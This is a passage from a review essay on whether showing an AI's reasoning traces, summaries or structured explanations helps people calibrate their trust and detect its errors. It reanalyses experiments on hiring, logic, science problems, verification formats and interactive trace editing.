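Here n is the number of answers, cᵢ is her stated confidence that answer i is right, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Someone who states 50 per cent confidence every time scores 0.25 however many answers are right, because the gap between cᵢ and yᵢ is always 0.5.

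Suppose that 70 per cent of a person's answers are right. If she always states 90 per cent confidence, she is overconfident and scores 0.25, the same as if she had always stated 50 per cent. If she always states 70 per cent, she scores 0.21. Her confidence then matches her accuracy overall, but it doesn't help anyone tell which of her answers are wrong.

Fernandes and colleagues therefore measure separately the two qualities that the Brier score combines. Calibration bias, a person's average confidence minus the share of her answers that are right, shows whether she is overconfident overall. Two other measures show whether her confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. One is the confidence gap, her average confidence when right minus her average confidence when wrong. The other is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly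 chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The person who always says 70 per cent has a calibration bias of zero, but her confidence gap is also zero and her probability is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

All these measures describe a person's confidence in her own final answers. They can show that an explanation has made her overconfident, but not how much she trusts the AI, since she may be confident in an answer because she rejected the AI's.

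### Evidence that trust has improved

The best evidence of well-placed trust is how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they reject its wrong ones, reported together. If one rate rises and the other doesn't fall, people are relying on the AI more accurately. Both rates are higher with interface C than with A. When one rises and the other falls, as happens between A and B, the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones roughly indicates whether they have become better at telling them apart. Which interface is preferable may still depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

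A higher agreement rate or questionnaire score can't support the claim that trust has improved, because either may rise when people become less critical. Higher team accuracy means that the pair is doing better, which may be all an employer wants to know, but as (2A − 1)d shows, it can also rise because people have become less critical. Lower false trust supports the claim only if the AI's accuracy is the same in both conditions and people haven't started rejecting more right answers.

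Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires risk, so a questionnaire that asks people whether they trust an AI with a trivial task doesn't measure trust. Palod and colleagues gave participants a small stake by paying a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

None of these measures shows what caused the trust. To find out, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the AI better or worse, and then measuring trust again. If trust rises or falls with the AI's quality, it was at least partly warranted. To test an interface that shows reasoning, researchers could replace some of the AI's sound arguments with faulty ones that are equally fluent. If readers trusted the faulty arguments just as much, their trust must have come from something other than the quality of the reasoning.

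## Does seeing the AI's reasoning make people's trust more accurate?

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared people who saw an AI's reasoning with people who saw only its answers. Those who saw the reasoning generally trusted the AI more or followed it more often, but neither reasoning traces nor summaries of the reasoning reliably helped them catch its mistakes. Results differed on whether seeing the reasoning led people to better answers, probably in part because participants in some experiments knew more, relative to the AI, than participants in others.

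### Hiring with a fact the AI lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people recruited online to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers determined the right decision with a formula that gave personality fit the most weight.

Participants studied ten past hiring decisions. For each new candidate, they then made a decision alone, saw an AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participant nor the AI knew the personality score. For the next 20, only the participant knew it, and the researchers told participants this. The score represented private knowledge, such as an impression from an interview. The researchers set the weights so that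 the AI would be more accurate than people without the score and less accurate than people with it.

The AI's data show why the missing score mattered. Two past candidates both scored 3 for education and 2 for experience, but only one got the job, and nothing in the data explained the difference.

One group saw only the AI's recommendation, another also read one argument for it, and a third read three.

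| | No reasoning | One argument | Three arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, personality score hidden | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, personality score shown | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from seeing the score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Every group sensibly followed the AI less when given a score that the AI didn't have. But people who read the AI's reasoning adjusted less, and the score improved their accuracy less. Showing three arguments did not raise agreement more reliably than showing one.

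Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning makes people use their own knowledge less. The agreement figures support this, because people who saw the reasoning followed the AI about four points more often in the second phase, when they were better informed than it was. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Between the two phases, accuracy rose by 15.0 points with reasoning and 18.2 points without it. But the researchers also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when following the AI was a good policy. That higher starting point would shrink the gain even if people decided equally well in the second phase, so the difference in gains doesn't by itself show that reasoning led to worse decisions once people had the personality score.

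Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a long raw trace, and the researchers used further prompts to turn it into the readable versions participants saw. The prompt for the longer version asked for three reasons supporting the decision, told as though the AI were still making up its mind. The prompt for the shorter version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide".

In the published example, the AI recommends rejecting a candidate with 1 for education and 3 for experience. The shorter text cites an earlier applicant who had 4 for education and the same experience and did not get the job, but omits another who had 4 for education and less experience and did get it. Although the text reads like thinking, it presents a one-sided argument. Chen and colleagues had suggested that a model's reasoning might help people because it contains self-checks and signs of uncertainty, which this rewriting was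 likely to remove. Their results therefore apply more directly to polished summaries than to reasoning traces, though most users see summaries.

### Logic problems with a summary or a full trace

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot at least once on each problem and could ask it further questions. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and a third saw its full reasoning first and then pressed a button if they wanted the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI models scored five out of ten.

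| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 6.5 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is the cleanest, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust, but people solved essentially the same number of problems, and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their own answers were right. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that reasoning would improve scores and that summaries would help people judge their own performance, but neither prediction held. All three groups also had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 a person would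 get by always reporting 50 per cent confidence.

The full-trace group solved fewer problems and overestimated its score by more than the answer-only group. But it used a different model, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 does not provide its full traces. The two models were matched on score, but not on writing style or the kinds of mistakes they made. The button was another difference between the groups. The drop in performance may therefore come from the length of the trace, the model's style, or the way the interface presented the trace. The paper's discussion places the full-trace group at the AI's level, although the group's average of 5.46 was reliably above 5.

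All three groups beat the AI's score of five, but no group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the AI helped them. The researchers deliberately included problems that the models got wrong, and people working alone might have solved six or more.

Participants who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their own thinking tended to overestimate their scores slightly more. The correlation was weak, at 0.18, but we would expect a negative one if users who consider themselves vigilant corrected for persuasive explanations.

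### Five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test of the three, because participants had to judge whether each of the AI's answers was correct. The problems came from a set based on a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the reasoning, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of which were correct.

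The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either DeepSeek R1's full trace, a summary of that trace, a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. A second DeepSeek model wrote both explanations without access to the correct answer.

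In the table below, the rejection rates and the gaps between acceptance of right and wrong answers are calculated from the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Gap | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
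| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 49.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, acceptance of right answers rose by 14.6 points with traces, while acceptance of wrong answers barely changed. These figures do not fit their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. A merely persuasive text would raise acceptance of both, as interface B did in the invented example. People who read traces judged correctly as often as people who read two-sided arguments.

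The two-sided explanation and summaries both led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with no explanation. The margins were smaller for summaries, but the paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that did both. False trust fell from 47.3 per cent with the answer alone to 41.9 per cent with the trace, although the paper's introduction says that traces increased it.

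The paper's claim holds only in a narrower form. Traces made people more willing to accept right answers but didn't help them detect errors. People who saw traces rejected 46.0 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 45.8 per cent for people who saw only the answers. The hypothesis about readable reasoning depends on traces helping people detect errors.

With groups this small, even these patterns are uncertain. In the paper's main statistical model, people who saw two-sided arguments judged answers more accurately than people who saw answers alone (p = 0.032, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). But the 95 per cent interval for the simple difference of 7.3 points runs from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. People who saw two-sided arguments also caught more errors than people who saw answers alone (p = 0.156) or traces (p =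 0.139), but both differences could be due to chance. They caught errors reliably better than people who saw one-sided arguments (p = 0.017). The paper reports no test of traces against answers alone.

The two-sided explanation makes people look for reasons to doubt, but those reasons may be unrelated to the AI's actual answer. In the paper's example, the AI has solved an integral correctly. The case against it lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none that the AI made. That may be why people who read both sides rejected 32 per cent of right answers, compared with 25 per cent for trace readers, although this difference could also be due to chance. According to Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (2025) similarly found that other interventions reduced over-reliance on language models but did not make reliance more appropriate.

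### Reviewing an AI that is usually right

The AI in this experiment was right half the time, but many people use AI systems that do much better. To improve on an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer must reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right ones. The trace readers rejected 46 per cent of wrong answers and 25 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 1.6 for the two-sided group and 1.2 for the answer-only group.

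Suppose people with these rejection rates reviewed 1,000 answers, of which 900 were right, and that rejecting an answer meant switching to the only other option. People who read the trace would correct 46 wrong answers but change 225 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 721 right. People who read two-sided arguments would correct 53 and spoil 291, leaving 662 right. People who saw only the answer would end with 589 right. All three groups would do worse than if they had accepted every answer, which would leave 900 right.

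This calculation favours the trace readers by assuming that they found the right answer whenever they rejected a wrong one. Most problems in the experiment had four options or a numerical answer, and few of the participants could have found the right one. If the trace readers never did, only 675 answers would be right. The calculation may also underestimate them, because people who knew that the AI was usually right would probably reject fewer answers, both right and wrong. But even if they still caught 46 per cent of the errors, they would have to cut their rejections of right answers from 25 per cent to about 5 per cent to match the AI's accuracy.

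By this calculation, the best type of explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. Traces and two-sided arguments do equally well when it is right half the time. Traces do better when it is right more often, because there are more right answers that people could wrongly reject. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, two-sided arguments would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of a drug dose or a bridge design, but probably not of a restaurant recommendation.

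### Sources, contradictions and reported benefits

People seem to resist a language model's errors better when it gives sources or when its explanation contains inconsistencies. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied people answering general knowledge questions with a model's help. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when either of these features was present.

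Sources and inconsistencies probably help readers in different ways. A source lets readers check a claim against something the model did not write. An inconsistency shows that at least one statement in the explanation is false, and readers can notice it without knowing the subject. Either gives readers a specific reason to reject an answer, which a fluent argument for a wrong answer does not. This suggests that developers who rewrite a model's reasoning as a consistent summary may remove some of its most useful parts.

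The ChatBench workers' results with the weaker model also suggest that reading an AI's responses may help people judge them. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Von Zahn and colleagues (2025) in which explanations helped people judge their own performance better, particularly when the explanations showed where the AI's logic differed from theirs. But those explanations faithfully described how a prediction model worked. Language models' traces may not have the same benefit, because they often misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

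*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from a proposed system in which groups of experts and AI agents handle a simulated urban emergency, with 72 per cent fewer civilian casualties than under a conventional arrangement. The system combines explanations with a shared picture of the situation, automatic assignment of tasks and structured feedback from the experts, so we can learn little from the overall result about what the explanations contributed. Casualties also don't measure whether the experts learned to tell good advice from bad, since the system could have saved lives just by assigning tasks faster.

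### Why reasoning raises trust

One explanation is fluency. People often take ease of reading as a sign that they understand something or that it is true. A well-organised solution to a logic problem can make readers feel that they have worked through the problem themselves. One participant in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues wrote that the AI had guided them "step by step" and made them more confident in choosing the right answer.

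Fernandes and colleagues looked for this effect with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. Traces and summaries both raised trust and made the interaction more interesting and enjoyable. When the researchers analyzed trust and enjoyment together, only enjoyment predicted how much people overestimated their scores. They interpreted this as support for the fluency account.

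The support is indirect, because people can enjoy an interaction without finding the text easy to read. On the questions that covered clarity and ease of use, summaries did not score reliably higher than bare answers. People also gave their ratings at the end of the session, so some may have enjoyed it more because they thought they had done well. A better test would vary the fluency of the text while keeping its content fixed.

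A second explanation is that the reasoning persuades people. A text that argues for one conclusion reminds readers of the evidence for it and omits the evidence against it, as in the hiring example. The contrast between one-sided and two-sided arguments in the experiment by Palod and colleagues fits this explanation well. But research on persuasion has generally found that more elaborate arguments persuade more, and in the hiring experiment three arguments had about the same effect as one. Perhaps one plausible argument was enough because the decision was worth only 7.5 cents.

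An explanation may also raise trust regardless of what it contains. Fernandes and colleagues cite work by Eiband and colleagues (2019) showing that explanations with no useful content can influence trust in a system. None of the three experiments included such an explanation. But Chen and colleagues did show the no-reasoning group an "AI is thinking" message for as long as the shorter reasoning took to appear, so waiting for the AI, or knowing that it could reason, doesn't explain why the other groups agreed more with the AI.

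Presence alone can't be the whole story, because people responded very differently to different traces. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The following counts are arithmetic from the percentages in the paper:

| Trace readers' rating | Answers | Of these, right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
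| Trace was helpful | 113 | 62 (55%) | 98 (87%) | 8 of 51 |
| Trace was not helpful | 87 | 38 (44%) | 31 (36%) | 38 of 49 |

People's decisions closely followed whether they found a trace helpful, even though this was only a weak sign that the answer was right. They missed most of the errors when they found the trace helpful and caught most of them when they did not. Two-sided arguments weakened this link, since people who found them helpful still rejected 36 of 66 wrong answers. However, participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

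Participants' sense of understanding also depended little on where the text came from. They most often said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, though a different model wrote that argument after seeing the answer. They said this least often about the trace, the only text written while the AI was working out its answer.

The three accounts could all be true, and these experiments can't separate them. Fluent text is usually more persuasive, and any explanation may suggest that the answer was worked out carefully. Developers could reduce each effect in a different way, by making the text less polished, including reasons for doubt, or leaving out the explanation.

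### Where the results agree, and for whom

The experiments all show that seeing an AI's reasoning can raise people's trust in it or agreement with it without helping them detect its errors. Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited by Palod and colleagues, similarly found that explanations from earlier AI systems increased people's agreement with recommendations whether or not the recommendations were right.

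Whether reading the AI's reasoning improves people's answers may depend on how much they know or can work out without the AI. The science problems were too hard for most participants, so they had little to lose by relying on the AI, and reading a trace seems to have helped them recognise right answers. In the second phase of the hiring task, participants had information the AI lacked, so following the AI more closely was a poor policy. People could do some of the reasoning in the logic problems themselves, and summaries made no difference to their scores. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and differences in the texts, tasks and models may matter just as much.

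It does fit another result from the science problems. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who also saw the trace. Among people who said they could not solve the problem, the figures were 47 per cent without the trace and 59 per cent with it. This contrast raises the possibility that traces are least useful to the people best able to check them, but it is only suggestive because the subgroups are small and people chose their own category.

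None of the three experiments recruited experts working in their own field. About 60 per cent of participants in the hiring experiment had some hiring experience, but the researchers' invented formula gave them little chance to use it. Chen and colleagues suggest that expertise could make people harder or easier to sway. A doctor might resist the AI's argument because she is confident in her own knowledge, or accept it more readily if it uses the technical language she associates with competent colleagues.

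The experiments also tested only people who were new to the AI. Each participant worked through 8 to 40 cases, and those in the hiring experiment were never told which of their decisions were right. A programmer who has used the same coding agent for six months has seen some of its code fail tests despite a plausible explanation. She may have learned which kinds of argument to distrust, but she may equally have stopped reading the explanations. Human-AI symbiosis is supposed to last, so evidence from long-term users would be more relevant to it than evidence from a single session.

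## Which presentations of reasoning help people find mistakes?

Reading DeepSeek R1's traces did not help people catch its errors on engineering entrance problems. Most of these people could not have solved the problems themselves, and checking a physics derivation takes much of the knowledge needed to write one. For readers who lack that knowledge, how the AI presents its reasoning may matter less than whether the reasoning makes the answer easier to check than to work out.

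### The cost of checking an answer

Suppose someone wants to know whether 8,633 is prime. To find out by hand, she would have to divide it by one prime after another, and only the 24th would divide it evenly. If an AI tells her that 8,633 is 89 × 97, she can confirm that it isn't prime with one multiplication.

Suppose an AI advises a doctor to give more fluid to a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It explains that the patient's age and low blood pressure were the biggest factors in its advice. The doctor can confirm both facts from the chart and still not know whether more fluid is the right treatment. To find out, she has to think the case through as she would have without the AI.

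*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments in which a person worked with an AI. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, pairs who saw only the AI's answers and its confidence did too, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. This pattern supports the theory, but less strongly than a successful prediction would, because Fok and Weld devised the theory to explain existing results. They also decided themselves which explanations allowed verification.

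Their theory also explains why spotting a bad argument has limited value. An AI can reach a wrong answer through plausible reasoning, and the reader then sees nothing wrong. It can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and a reader who notices the flaw may reject the answer. Even a reader who avoids both mistakes has to solve the problem from scratch.

When checking is easy, even a weak AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies only 10 per cent of images correctly but whose explanations always let people tell when it is right. Someone who scores 80 per cent alone would accept the AI's correct answers, work out the rest herself, and score 82 per cent. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, she would score 98 per cent.

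For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important than ease of checking. But they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses over time, which matters more in a lasting partnership than in a one-off decision.

### When people bother to check

People don't always check an answer, even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer.

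Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could find the mistake.

In the first study, the highlighted route made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit on the medium mazes too, so an explanation may have to save a lot of effort before it changes what people do. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and also fell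 when correct answers earned more money.

A simple calculation shows how much effort a check is worth. Let A be the AI's accuracy, d the share of its errors that the check reveals, and L the loss from accepting a wrong answer. Ignoring false alarms, checking pays if

Cost of checking < (1 − A) × d × L

Suppose a mistake wastes an hour and a check catches half of all mistakes. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a check saves three minutes on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. The limit falls to 18 seconds if the AI is right 99 per cent of the time. As AI systems improve, people will reasonably stop checking unless checks become faster or the stakes are high.

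The maze studies show that people will use an explanation that makes an answer easy to check, but few tasks allow such an easy check. Even for mazes, Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted route can show that there is a way out, but not that it leads to the nearest exit. A false assumption in a language model's reasoning is also rarely as easy to spot as a route that crosses a wall.

### Six ways to present a solution

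*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) compared six formats for a model's written reasoning. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, worked with problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic. GPT-5 wrote all the solutions. The researchers kept 27 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. They then made 42 faulty solutions, each with one planted error, from nine of these problems.

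Each participant looked for errors in one problem, presented in all six formats. Some versions were sound and others faulty.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Faulty solutions flagged | Faulty step located | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain steps | 22% | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
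| Majority vote among several attempts | 0% | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

The remaining 10 per cent saw no difference in helpfulness. The column for locating the faulty step includes only people who pointed to a particular step. The majority-vote format has larger counts because participants judged three attempts each.

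Plans were the most popular format, but people who read plain steps were much better at locating the error and wrongly flagged fewer sound solutions. People flagged more than 90 per cent of faulty solutions in every format, and the rate was lowest for plain steps, so the figures don't support Lim and colleagues' conclusion that plain steps also make people better at detecting that a solution contains an error.

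False alarms matter because they lead to wrong overrides, and a reviewer needs a ratio of right to wrong overrides above nine to improve on an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. If participants had rejected every solution they flagged, the ratio would have been about 12 with plain steps and 5 with plans. Only plain steps appear to meet that threshold, but just two people raised a false alarm with them, and a third would have lowered the ratio to about 8. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

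The difference in locating errors, 95.5 per cent against 57.1, is harder to attribute to chance. But four of the formats, including plain steps and plans, had only six faulty solutions each, so a few unusually obvious or obscure errors could have produced much of the gap. The plan format may be an example, since none of the 12 people who found the faulty step chose the researchers' label for the type of error.

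The high detection rates are also partly due to the study's design. Participants who had already read a correct solution to a problem could notice when a later version gave a different figure. Someone using an AI at work normally sees only one solution and has nothing to compare it with.

The solutions averaged just under four steps. A current reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and a plan or headings could well help someone read a text that long. The participants also read text that GPT-5 had written for display, not its hidden reasoning trace. The study therefore shows that extra organisation can make a short explanation harder to check, but it doesn't show that people could check a long, raw trace without it.

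### Graphs, highlights and program-like steps

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025), an earlier study, found that structure helped. It analysed results from 125 university students who checked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student used one of four formats: ordinary text, text divided into steps that the student could move through with buttons, steps set out like lines of a computer program, or a graph in which lines connected each quantity to the quantities it came from.

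| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group. The first column is therefore weak evidence, and the study barely measured false alarms. The figures for locating the faulty step are more informative because a student could not find that step just by calling every solution wrong. All three interactive formats did reliably better than ordinary text on that measure, but not reliably better than each other.

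The abstract says that interactive formats led to faster responses, but none of the differences in time between pairs of formats was statistically significant. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, locating the error and time, so at least two of the three are almost certainly wrong.

All three interactive formats did about equally well, so the features they shared, rather than the graph, may explain most of the improvement. All three showed the problem beside the solution, listed its main quantities, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. These features would have helped a student notice that the solution used 10 tiles when the problem specified 20.

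### Why structure helps in one study and not in the other

"Structure" covers two different things in these studies. A plan describes what the AI is going to do. The colours and connecting lines show where each figure came from. In the school trip example, the AI could have presented its mistake of leaving out the adults in either of these invented ways:

| Presentation | Text |
|---|---|
| With a plan | "Plan: count the passengers, compare with the seats, compare the prices. There are 28 passengers. Both coaches are large enough. The 30-seat coach is cheaper." |
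| With the source of each figure | "Passengers: 28 pupils (from your question) + 0 adults (assumed) = 28. Seats: 30 (from your question). The 30-seat coach is large enough and cheaper." |

The plan is sensible. The AI made the mistake while carrying it out, so the plan gives the teacher one more thing to read before she reaches the mistake. The version with sources shows her the false assumption and labels it as an assumption. She still has to know that three colleagues are coming to see that it is false, but she doesn't have to work out what the AI assumed.

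This account also fits a result from the study by Lim and colleagues, in which people located the error much more often when the solution was a series of smaller questions than when it began with a plan. Each small question has its own answer, which a reader can check separately. With plans, participants could see how the solution was organised but did not know where to look for mistakes. Sixty per cent could point to a place where the reasoning changed direction, but participants agreed only weakly on which step mattered most.

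No experiment has tested this explanation by adding a plan and adding sources to the same solutions. The two studies also differ in other ways that could account for their results. Readers did far worse with ordinary text in the study by Zhou and colleagues than with plain steps in the later one, so the interactive formats had more room for improvement. This gap may reflect the wording of the solutions, the kinds of error, or the chance to compare six versions of one problem.

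### Marking suspicious steps in a long trace

Colours and arrows can guide a reader through five steps, but few people will inspect 100 steps one by one. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, March 2026) introduced ReasonDiag, a system that checks long traces for errors and shows how those errors spread.

ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier statements each one depends on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. In the paper's example, a model calculates how long ago the Hubble Space Telescope was launched. It wrongly gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The subtraction is correct, but the false date makes the result wrong. ReasonDiag marks the false date in red and draws a red line from it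 to the steps that rely on it.

One participant used these lines on a 97-step mathematical trace. She followed the red path back from the answer and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. Another examined a trace about baseball statistics. The model had introduced a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and then treated it as established in later steps, so a reader who saw only those steps would not have known that the model had been guessing.

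The weakness of ReasonDiag is that most of its warnings are false. On 13 traces that people had checked by hand, it found an average of 80 per cent of the errors, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it marked were actually wrong. A simpler method, in which GPT-5 judged the sentences directly, found 66 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of its warnings were right. Suppose a trace has 90 checkable sentences, about the average in the test, and 20 of them are wrong. At these rates, the two methods would produce roughly the following:

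| | ReasonDiag | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked | 16 | 13 |
| Sound sentences marked | 36 | 17 |
| Errors left unmarked | 4 | 7 |

A ReasonDiag user would have 52 sentences to check instead of 90. The saving may be larger in practice, because 44 per cent of the false warnings arose when the system wrongly marked an early statement and then marked later steps that depended on it. Someone who follows the lines back and sees that the early statement is correct can dismiss the later warnings too. But people may read unmarked sentences less carefully, and some of those are wrong.

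Chen, Sritharan and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used the system. Participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors, but one said that finding the cause still took a fair amount of reasoning, and another found it impossible to follow the lines once there were too many. Chen and colleagues write that the system helps more than plain text alone, but no participant used plain text for comparison. Ratings are also poor evidence of whether a format helps, since participants in the six-format study liked plans that didn't help them locate mistakes.

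### Approving a coding agent's plan

Many coding agents can present a plan and wait for the programmer's approval before changing any files. None of these studies tested this, but their results suggest how much approval can achieve.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to give a discount to customers who have placed more than ten orders. The agent proposes to count each customer's orders, apply the discount at checkout and write tests. The programmer can read this plan in a few seconds and, if the agent has misunderstood the request, stop it before it writes 2,000 lines of code. But she can't tell from the plan whether cancelled orders will count towards the ten, or whether the finished code will apply the discount twice.

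Participants in the six-format study had both the plan and the worked solution, but those who pointed to a step as the mistake still picked the wrong one more than 40 per cent of the time. A programmer who approves a plan before the agent writes the code has only the plan to check. Her approval is evidence that the agent is attempting the right task, but the code still needs a separate check.

An agent could make the plan easier to check by listing the source of each decision, as in the second version of the coach example. If an item reads "Count all orders, including cancelled ones (assumed)," the programmer knows exactly what to confirm. The agent could also link each item to the files it changed and to a test, and report anywhere it departed from what she had approved. She could then compare the finished work with the plan without reading every line.

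Approving an agent's steps takes attention, as checking its reasoning does, so the effort has to be weighed against the mistakes it prevents. If the agent asked for approval of every small edit, the effort would soon outweigh the benefit, and the programmer would probably start approving edits without reading them. It makes more sense for the agent to ask before steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting customer records.

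In programming, tests are the closest equivalent to the highlighted route through a maze, because a programmer can run a test far faster than she can study the code. If a test fails, either the code or the test is wrong. If it passes, the code meets the conditions written into the test, but those conditions may be wrong. For example, if the agent wrongly assumed that cancelled orders count toward a discount and wrote both the code and the test on that assumption, the test will pass even though the discount goes to the wrong customers.

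## How can people correct the AI's reasoning and add what it does not know?

A programmer may know that cancelled orders should not count towards a discount, but the coding agent can't use that fact until she tells it. People who can read a model's reasoning could also use it to give the model information, by changing a step and having the model continue from the changed version. This helps only if people supply what they know and the model uses it.

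### Turning a trace into a tree

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a prototype that displays a reasoning trace as a tree of topics. DeepSeek R1 writes the trace, and GPT-4o divides it into general topics with narrower points beneath them. Each topic or point appears as a box, or node. The user can add, edit or delete nodes, or have the model regenerate them. Hippo then replaces the original reasoning with the edited text, and DeepSeek R1 writes its answer from that.

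GPT-4o also identifies points where the user's circumstances matter. If someone asks where to go for spring break and the trace contains a question about their budget, Hippo pauses and prompts them for the answer. An early version paused at every node, which required too much attention.

Sixteen people each worked on two everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who resent help. They used Hippo for one and an editable plain-text trace for the other, then rated both.

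| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Plain text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Awareness of the model's assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

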